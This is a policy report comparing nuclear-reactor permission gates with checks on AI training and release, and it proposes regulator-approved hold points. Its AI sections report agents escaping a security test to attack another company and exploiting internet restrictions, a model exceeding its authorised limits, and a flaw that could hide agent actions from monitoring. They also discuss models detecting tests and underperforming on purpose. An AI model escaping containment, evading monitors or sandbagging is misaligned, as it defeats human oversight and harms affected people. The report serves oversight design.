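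A permission gate adds the cost of delay only if it holds up the whole project. ONR advises licensees to allow three months for a permission, but a licensee that submits its evidence three months before finishing the physical work may lose no time. Recorded waits at late gates are short. The NRC made its findings on each of the two new Vogtle reactors within eight days of the company completing its list of required checks, and OPG waited a total of 15 days at Darlington unit 4's hold points. Longer waits tend to come earlier. The NRC took nearly four years to decide on the Vogtle licences, but the owners had spent only a small part of the eventual cost by then.

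### American reactors in the 1970s and 1980s

US reactors finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, according to the political scientist Roger Pielke in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* By the late 1970s, reactors of the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months. Regulation tightened over the same period, and economists tried to measure how much of the extra cost it explained.

Charles Komanoff, an American energy analyst, published one of the best-known regressions of reactor costs in 1981, using 46 reactors. He had no direct measure of regulation, so he used the total capacity of the nuclear industry, on the theory that regulators demand more of each plant as the number of plants grows. Costs rose with that total. But anything else that worsened year by year, such as a shortage of experienced welders, would have produced much the same result.

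*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other regressions, which compared the companies doing the work. The US Energy Information Administration studied 67 reactors and found that costs were 35 per cent lower where the owner managed construction itself. Komanoff found that costs fell by 7 per cent with each doubling of the number of plants that a design firm had built. All these companies faced the same federal regulator, so management seems to have mattered a good deal. However, the utilities that managed their own construction may have been the most capable ones to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect of doing so.

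The strongest evidence against the regulator from this period concerns rework. The NRC ordered design changes to plants under construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Builders had to remove or alter finished work, and the owners paid interest for longer. These orders applied whether or not a plant was near a permission gate. Many of them addressed weaknesses that the accident had revealed, so part of the cost came from the NRC's earlier decision to license designs with those weaknesses.

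### Comparing countries

Reactor costs have not risen steadily in every country, as they should have if regulation everywhere made reactors steadily more expensive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58 per cent of all reactors built by then. Costs rose much more slowly in many of these countries than in the United States, and in some countries and periods they fell. The study concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

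The figures are overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that this measure leaves out much of the real cost. They also criticised the French data and the inclusion of early experimental and demonstration reactors, which they thought made the trends misleading. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs.

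Overnight costs are better for judging whether the same building work became more expensive, because they exclude interest, and interest rates differ between countries and decades. But they also leave out most of the cost of waiting, so this dataset can't show whether gates are cheap or expensive.

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, also used data from seven countries and found that costs fell quickly until the late 1960s and 1970s, then began to rise quickly. Stricter rules spreading between regulators could explain a change in several countries at about the same time, but so could larger reactors, or early plants that suppliers had sold at a loss to win business.

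More recent building times are a better test of gates. Since 1990, China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors in less than the global median time, according to *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). All three require permission to build and to operate, so a country can have permission gates and still build quickly. These countries' cost figures are mostly unaudited, but the construction dates are much easier to check.

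### Where the extra money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that repeating a design had not made American plants cheaper. For three of the four main US designs, the first plant was the least expensive.

They then divided the cost of one standard design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. The government database that supplied the figures lists new safety rules, owners' reactions to them, constant design changes, strict quality paperwork and low morale as causes, but not how much each contributed. Redrawing a pipe support costs the same whether the NRC asked for the change or an engineer made a mistake, so the accounts alone don't show how much of the increase came from regulation.

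The researchers modelled how the cost of the containment building, the airtight structure around a reactor, changed from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to inspections and safety checks that interrupted the work, and another 30 per cent to research and development that changed the design. Most of the rest came from worsening performance on site.

That estimate is the most careful available, but it covers a building whose direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's total. When productivity fell for several reasons at once, the researchers divided the fall among them, so the 30 per cent depends on how they did so. In the later years the biggest change was a steel shell five times as thick, which Westinghouse adopted for the AP1000 so that air could cool it during an accident. Westinghouse wanted a simpler and safer plant, and nobody can say how much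 of that decision to attribute to regulation.

In 2026, Forsyth and colleagues compared two official cost models of the same type of US reactor, one for a well-run project and one for a typical project. The well-run project cost $1.456 billion in 1987 dollars and took 72 months, while the typical one cost $2.529 billion and took 98 months. With interest at 4 per cent, the difference came to $1.31 billion, and they then estimated who had caused it.

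| Cause | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The regulator's share comes to about $290 million and a little over three months. But the model assumes that the regulator causes all the rework from starting with an incomplete design, and calculates that rework as whatever remains after subtracting the mistakes of designers and builders. A lower rating for the builders' competence therefore reduces the regulator's share. A company that starts building before its engineers have finished may also be responsible for the rework. The model covers rework, low productivity, late equipment and the resulting interest, but has no category for waiting at a gate.

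### Four late reactor projects

The most recent large projects in the United States and western Europe all ran years late. The figures below use different price bases, so they are better for showing the size of each overrun than for comparing projects.

| Project | Early estimate | Later figure | Planned start | Actual or expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | $14 billion | About $35 billion | 2016–17 | 2023–24 |
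| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | About €3 billion | About €11 billion | 2009 | 2023 |
| Flamanville 3, France | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion, without interest | 2012 | Joined the grid in December 2024 |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | £18 billion | £31–35 billion, estimated in January 2024 | 2025 | 2029–31 for the first reactor |

At Vogtle, the NRC's demand for a licence amendment held up the first foundation, as an earlier section described. The builders' performance was a much larger problem. By 2020–21, work that should have taken 100 hours was taking 130 to 140, according to Forsyth and colleagues. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and V.C. Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's estimating guidelines assume. Westinghouse, the main contractor, went bankrupt in 2017.

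By 2012, before anyone had poured concrete for the reactors, the companies involved in the Vogtle nuclear project were in dispute over $800 million of costs from delays in getting regulatory approvals. They also disagreed over design changes and $58 million in extra excavation charges. Each company gains by blaming someone else, so a claim in a lawsuit is weak evidence of what caused a delay.

Construction of Olkiluoto 3 started in 2005 with much of the detailed design unfinished. STUK, the Finnish regulator, investigated early problems with the concrete base and the steel lining, and found that some subcontractors had no nuclear experience and did not understand what the work required. The supplier, a consortium of Areva and Siemens, complained that its customer, TVO, took too long to approve documents, while TVO blamed the supplier. Documents had to pass through TVO before STUK saw them,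 so part of the alleged delay came before the regulator's review. In 2018 the supplier agreed to pay TVO €450 million.

Flamanville 3 is the clearest case of expensive rework ordered by a regulator. Some welds in the steam pipes fell short of the quality that EDF had promised, and EDF wanted to start the reactor and repair eight of the hardest ones later. The regulator, ASN, refused in June 2019, and EDF postponed fuel loading to the end of 2022 and added €1.5 billion to its estimate. ASN's decision determined when EDF did the repairs, but the fault arose because EDF had not passed its own quality standard on to the companies making the welds. Part of the €1.5 billion is the extra cost of repairing the welds in a nearly finished plant, which EDF could have avoided by checking them sooner.

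The argument over Hinkley Point C is about design changes made in advance. In January 2024 EDF said that British regulations had required 7,000 substantial changes to the French design, which increased the amount of steel by 35 per cent and concrete by 25 per cent. Supporters of reform treat the number of changes as a measure of the costs that regulators impose.

Some of the changes certainly came from regulators. During the design assessment, British inspectors objected that the reactor's control and safety computers depended on each other too much, and the designers added a backup system that does not use computers. The French and Finnish regulators raised the same concern in 2009. It is harder to say whether regulators required many of the other changes, because ONR sets goals and the licensee chooses how to meet them. A thicker wall might be the only way to satisfy the law, or just the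 option that EDF expected to cause the least argument.

EDF gave the cost of civil engineering and the longer time needed to install electrical and mechanical equipment as the main reasons for its 2024 cost increase. The extra steel and concrete would have added to both. Dividing the 7,000 changes between the regulator's demands, EDF's caution and ordinary improvements would require a list that gives the origin of each change.

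### The British Taskforce

The British government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead an independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in 2025. His final report that November, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and described regulation as "central to this relative decline". It also blamed indecisive ministers and companies with little reason to control their costs.

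The report does not estimate how much of the cost regulation causes. It relies on case studies and interviews, and does not cite the evidence for the case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Its examples cover most kinds of delay. At Winfrith, a closed reactor site in Dorset, a change of regulator led to the withdrawal of an approved plan for removing asbestos. The resulting 12-month delay cost about £8.5 million and did not change how the work was done. This delay was pure waiting, though its cost was small compared with that of a power station.

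The larger savings seem to come from design. Fingleton describes how some ONR inspectors challenged the position of a fuel pool in a Japanese reactor design and proposed alternatives such as a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after the company had spent much time and money defending it. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on a new building by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection, which British law already allowed. Another company told the Taskforce that it had avoided factory-built modules partly because it thought the regulator would dislike them, but the regulator said that nobody had asked.

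The Taskforce made 47 recommendations, and the UK government accepted all of them in principle. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it committed to carrying them out by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time. The table lists the recommendations most relevant to permissions.

| Taskforce's proposal | Government's plan | Delay it might reduce |
|---|---|---|
| One lead regulator for each major project, normally ONR | Start in March 2026 | Waiting |
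| A commission to make the final decision on major nuclear permissions | Create one by law to settle issues that regulators cannot agree on | Waiting and conflicting demands |
| Abolish separate justification decisions for new light-water reactors | Accepted in principle | Waiting |
| Replace "grossly disproportionate" with a test of proportionality | Define the term in law | Rework and advance redesign |
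| Have government define which risks are tolerable | Ask an expert panel, then revise regulators' guidance | Advance redesign |
| Shorten safety cases | Leave industry and regulators to lead | Paperwork before each gate |

The government's commission looks weaker than the one Fingleton proposed, which could also have decided planning appeals and given directions to regulators during an application. A lead regulator could help at sites like Winfrith, where several bodies oversee the same work, but it would do little about a design that the company has made too cautious on its own initiative.

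The proposed changes to risk standards could save more, but they also involve a choice about safety. Under ONR's guidance, inspectors need not press for improvements when the yearly dose to the public is below 0.02 millisieverts. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medicine. Fingleton argues that companies treat 0.02 as a target and pay to reach it for almost no health benefit. The argument is plausible, though the Taskforce gives no figure for how much the target adds to the cost of a reactor.

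Changing the ALARP test would go further. In the earlier example, the operator may well have to install the £1 million relief system under the current test, but could probably leave it out under an ordinary test of proportionality. The government says it will maintain the level of protection, but the new test would save very little unless it changed some decisions.

The government also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. That might help ONR recognise the cost of delay, but it would also give the safety regulator some responsibility for a goal that Britain and the United States have previously deliberately separated from safety.

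Reform was still at an early stage in August 2026. ONR had begun to revise its licensing guidance and was consulting on new safety assessment principles until 18 September. The final version was due in December. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a commentary by London barristers, judged that nothing ONR had done amounted to a "radical reset". The commission still needed legislation, and its role in granting site licences was unclear.

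The United States has put more weight on deadlines. President Trump's 2025 executive order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), and the NRC has since set deadlines for hearings. Deadlines can shorten the wait for a decision, but they don't prevent delays caused by defective welds or unfinished designs.

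### A record of time spent at each gate

The evidence supports less than companies usually claim. Regulation added to the cost of American reactors, most clearly when the NRC changed its requirements during construction, and it probably makes British designs more expensive. But nobody has shown that waiting for permission explains much of the overrun on any of the four recent projects. Existing studies cannot settle how much regulation costs, because their estimates rest on dates, cost totals or assumptions, and company accounts rarely record why each hour was worked.

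A project could keep a record that would answer the question much better.

| What to record at the time | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| When the plant was physically ready for the next step | Whether anyone was really waiting |
| When the company submitted complete evidence | Whether it applied late |
| The date of every question and answer | Whether the company or the regulator caused each delay |
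| When the regulator decided and when work resumed | The length of the wait, and any further delay by the company |
| Money spent so far and the interest rate | The cost of the wait |
| Who proposed each design change, why, and its cost | Rework, advance redesign and ordinary mistakes |

Suppose a company has spent £10 billion on a plant, asks for a release on 1 March and gets it on 1 June. If the plant was not ready until 20 May, the wait was 12 days and cost about £23 million, not three months and £175 million. If the company spent five of those days answering a question, the regulator's share was seven days and about £13 million. CNSC's letters on Darlington give the dates of OPG's requests and of the releases, but not when the reactor was ready for each step.

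The last row of the table would be the hardest to fill in honestly. An engineer who adds a wall because "ONR will want it" should have to cite a rule, a letter or a meeting. If the engineer can't, the record should list the change as the company's own choice, and a manager could then ask the regulator before paying for it. The company would have to write down the reason when it makes the change, because in a later dispute over money everyone would have a motive to remember it differently.

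Regulators already have many of these dates, but companies have the cost figures and often treat them as confidential. A government that lends to a project or guarantees its income could require the company to disclose both as a condition of support, and publish them once the plant is running.

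## Existing checks before AI training and release

As of early December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union and China required a company to get permission before training an AI model. China came closest to requiring permission, because a company there could not offer a model to the public until officials had accepted its filing. Elsewhere, the law required developers to disclose certain information, and developers had made their own promises about when they would hold back.

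A company builds a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. The company tests the model, often uses it internally, and then releases it.

A model can do harm before release, and a check at release would come too late to prevent it. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a security test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

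In the table, a permission means that the developer must wait for someone else's approval, a notice means that it must inform someone, and a promise is a commitment it makes itself.

| Check | Stage | Kind | If the developer goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Training, internal use, release | Promise | Usually no legal penalty |
| White House accord | Mainly testing and audit | Promise | No legal penalty |
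| EU AI Act | Training above a set size, and release | Notice | Fines; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| California | Release, with regular reports on internal use | Notice | Fines |
| New York, from January 2027 | Release | Notice | Fines |
| China | Release to the public | Permission in practice | Officials can stop the service |

### What the developers promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company dropped this commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

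Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its influence. The argument is reasonable, but any company can use it, so it weakens every voluntary check.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This is roughly one that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will also delay until its own are as good.

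The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*), so the promise may seldom apply. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes a similar internal structure at OpenAI, where a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. These bodies resemble NNB GenCo's panel and safety committee at Hinkley Point C, but no regulator makes a further decision after theirs.

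### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) linked the slowdown to the escape of an unreleased model and reported that OpenAI had moved resources to safety work.

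In September an agent training on search tasks found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot service. Users' images leaked as a result, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, blocked their internet access and had teams of agents try to break out. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

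OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

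OpenAI also shelved a finished model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so to improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions) and to protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model works, and anyone who steals them can run it. Dario Amodei's post describes a delay to pretraining, though some news reports called it a pause on releases. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted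 the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if unsatisfied with progress by January.

These decisions show that companies will sometimes accept a real commercial cost. Anthropic's decision is the most like a hold point, because it comes before a defined stage and before the company has spent most of the money. But in each case the company chose when to stop and judged for itself whether it was ready to continue. OpenAI's two training pauses were also responses to problems, more like shutting down a plant after a leak than stopping at a planned gate.

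### Outsiders who can look but not stop

Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI followed. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, six METR staff get access similar to that of the company's risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They cannot see user data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can ask it to remove information in predefined categories but cannot block publication.

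The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitment but thought the companies had withheld full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. Even with better access, METR would have no power to stop a training run, though it could publish a warning that might embarrass a company into stopping.

In the White House accord of September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with President Trump to have internal and external auditors assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

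### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, or ten million billion billion. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of knowing that it will. The developer can give this notice before training starts, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

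Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send the European Commission a report on a model's risks by the time they release it, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Commission does not approve the report or the release, but it can later fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or restrict or withdraw a model.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to companies with revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

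This last rule resembles licence condition 19, which requires a British nuclear licensee to follow the arrangements it has written. ONR can object if those arrangements are poor, but California doesn't approve the framework, and the company can revise it and choose which promises to include. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law alongside its main policy. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 and explained that its main framework includes practices beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

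New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Even the original would have let the developer judge the risk first, and the state could have challenged that judgment afterwards.

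China requires companies to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Legally, this is a filing, but in practice companies wait for it to go through before launching. Under the technical standard for the assessment, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political and social content. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so this check would not have caught an agent escaping during a test.

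### Proposals for a licence

Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing as one option in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted developers and others to agree safety standards, companies to register and report to the government, and a regulator to enforce the rules. The strongest form of enforcement would be to require a licence to release the most dangerous models, and possibly to develop them. They thought this requirement was justified only where the risk was very high and lighter measures seemed inadequate.

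In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether frontier AI could be regulated the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates new drugs, which it approves only after the company has tested them in required trials. They found that this process would fit frontier AI badly if copied directly. A drug is a defined product, whereas a model changes through further training and other companies build on it, and nobody can list all the harms to test for. They suggested that lighter regulation and better tests could help make approval workable.

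The American proposals since then differ most in who would have to prove what.

| Proposal | Stage | What would stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Release | The developer's refusal to take part in federal testing |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Release or use | A federal judge, at the government's request |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Training, internal use and release | The government, if capabilities outrun safeguards |
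| Jayapal's charter framework, 2026 | The company itself, and release of high-risk systems | Refusal of a charter or of approval |
| Casar-Sanders bill | Development of superintelligence | A ban |

A bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have made developers of the largest models submit them to an Energy Department testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. As introduced, it required developers to take part but not to get a favourable result. Similarly, British chemical operators must wait for the regulator's conclusions, whatever those are.

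Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a judge that a model posed a foreseeable danger in the near term, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The likely harm would have to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. A regulator with doubts but no proof would lose. NRC staff faced a similar difficulty when they tried to shut Davis-Besse in 2001.

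On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for risk assessments that cover internal training and use, and for compulsory testing by public agencies or licensed third parties. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under his proposal, the government could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. Anthropic plans to try 14 days. A fixed wait gives people time to find problems, but it is not a hold point because it ends whether or not anyone is satisfied.

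In September, OpenAI called for developers to produce safety cases before continuing frontier training runs. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, it proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI did not say who would enforce this.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, has proposed a framework that would require AI companies to hold a charter and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass government tests before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework is not yet a bill and does not define an AI company.

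None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had left House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto from Trump, who opposes rules that might slow the industry.

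### The case against licensing

Critics of licensing fear that it would protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and evaluators. These companies also help to write the rules, as Anthropic's draft bill shows. A size threshold would partly address this concern. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A start-up would not need a licence until it could afford to comply. But a threshold would not stop large companies from influencing the regulator, and a company below it could still build a dangerous model.

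The lack of an agreed standard is a harder problem. Anthropic acknowledges it cannot yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from newer reasoning methods, 凤凰网 reports.

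Supporters can reply that British regulators license reactors without a complete list of tests and instead require the company to argue that its plant is safe. The NRC also issues construction permits for reactors whose designs are unfinished. So the lack of a standard rules out a fixed list like the one at Vogtle, but regulators could still decide case by case.

Nuclear inspectors can compare a safety case with decades of good practice, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". Anthropic also warns that AI models, unlike pumps and valves, may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, so a good result could be misleading. Until evaluators can rule that out, a regulator would often have to refuse permission or rely on the developer's judgement.

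Opponents also say that licensing would be too slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. ONR advises nuclear licensees to allow three months for a permission, about twice the six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial". But much of the review can happen while the developer is still working. At Darlington, the owner waited 15 days in total at four hold points. Anthropic suggests that a single safety analysis could cover a broad category of models, so each release would not need its own.

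A rule that applied to every American developer would remove the fear of falling behind a domestic rival, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. It would not bind Chinese developers, and Trump cites the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei proposes blocking exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China so that American companies can move more carefully. That depends on the controls working, and nobody knows how large a lead they would preserve.

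Some critics think Amodei's proposals do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, which leaves the decision with the company.

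## Designing hold points for AI training and release

A hold point does the most good just before an activity becomes more dangerous. For a reactor, that moment is first criticality. An AI model becomes more dangerous when it can act on real computers, which now happens well before public release.

During pretraining a model only predicts text, so the main danger is that someone steals its weights. During reinforcement learning it often gets tools, such as the ability to run code, and a flaw in its isolation can then let it reach other people's systems, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. The model gains more access when staff start using it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's employees can connect internal models to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure.

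In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, whatever the plans for release.

A gate only at release would miss all this and might make it worse. In June 2026 the US government began approving access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer. thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who objected that this slowed the release of models but not their training. The gap between what companies have and what the public can examine would therefore keep widening.

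In other licensed industries, regulation starts before a product goes on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the examples of test reactors, which need a US construction permit and operating licence, and new aircraft, which need an experimental certificate before test flights.

### Six gates

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside users. The scheme below builds on this by adding gates within the research stage and giving three decisions to a regulator, meaning a public body with its own technical staff and the power to refuse permission.

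| Gate | Evidence | Release criteria | Who decides | If it stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Forecast of abilities from smaller runs, tests of weight security, a working stop control | Existing safeguards cover everything in the forecast | Regulator | Train a smaller model or improve security |
| Checkpoints during the run | Test results set beside the forecast | Results fall within the agreed range | Developer's independent safety team; regulator if results fall outside the range | Stop, and restart from an earlier checkpoint if necessary |
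| Before the model gets tools or internet access | Attempts to break out, and planted misbehaviour to test the monitoring | No known way out, and monitors catch an agreed share | Regulator | Keep the model sealed off with simulated tools |
| Before wide internal use | Records of a small trial, list of systems the model can reach | No unexplained attempt to exceed its authority | Developer's safety team; regulator can step in | Keep the small group and narrow the access |
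| Before release | Outside tests for misuse and deception, plan for withdrawing the model | Safeguards withstand the agreed tests | Regulator | Retrain, or offer limited access |
| After a major update | Comparison with the accepted model, list of new tools | The accepted safety case still describes the model | Developer classifies the change; regulator can call it in | Return to the accepted version |

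Each release would cover only the work up to the next gate, much as ONR let Hunterston B run only until its cores reached a set total output. Training with tools in a sealed environment would count as tool access, and a connection to the live internet would need a separate release.

A government could introduce the scheme gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a safety case before each one, and eventually wait for approval before starting. It points out that companies already plan and check these runs at length, so a large part of the review could happen during planning.

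### Setting criteria without an agreed standard

Nobody can yet say which test scores make a model safe, so the early criteria would depend mostly on how well the developer can predict the model's results. Before a run, the developer would state the range of results it expected at each checkpoint. If a result fell outside the range, training would stop until the developer could explain why. Commissioning engineers also compare predictions with measurements when they test a new reactor core.

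A wrong forecast suggests that the developer doesn't understand the model well enough to continue, though a correct one doesn't show that the model is safe. An unexpectedly low score matters as well as a high one, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The regulator would need to agree the forecast range beforehand, because a developer could otherwise make it so wide that any score would fall within it.

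At the gate for tool access, testers would check the monitoring. OpenAI also wants the industry's first common threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Suppose testers plant 300 forbidden actions and the monitor catches every one. With 95 per cent confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, if agents attempted 100 forbidden actions independently, the chance of the monitor missing at least one would be about 63 per cent. Even this estimate assumes that the planted actions resemble what a misbehaving model would do.

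### How far apart to put the checkpoints

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to a forum summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more calculations. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* noted that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and suggested that the risk could plausibly change within a threefold increase or less. Testing at every doubling would put at least one checkpoint within any threefold increase, but testing at every fourfold increase might put none there.

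Placing a checkpoint at each doubling of compute leaves a long gap at the end of a training run. If a 90-day run uses compute at a steady rate, the last doubling takes 45 days, when the model is most capable. A limit on the days between checkpoints would fix this. The limit would have to shorten over time, because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

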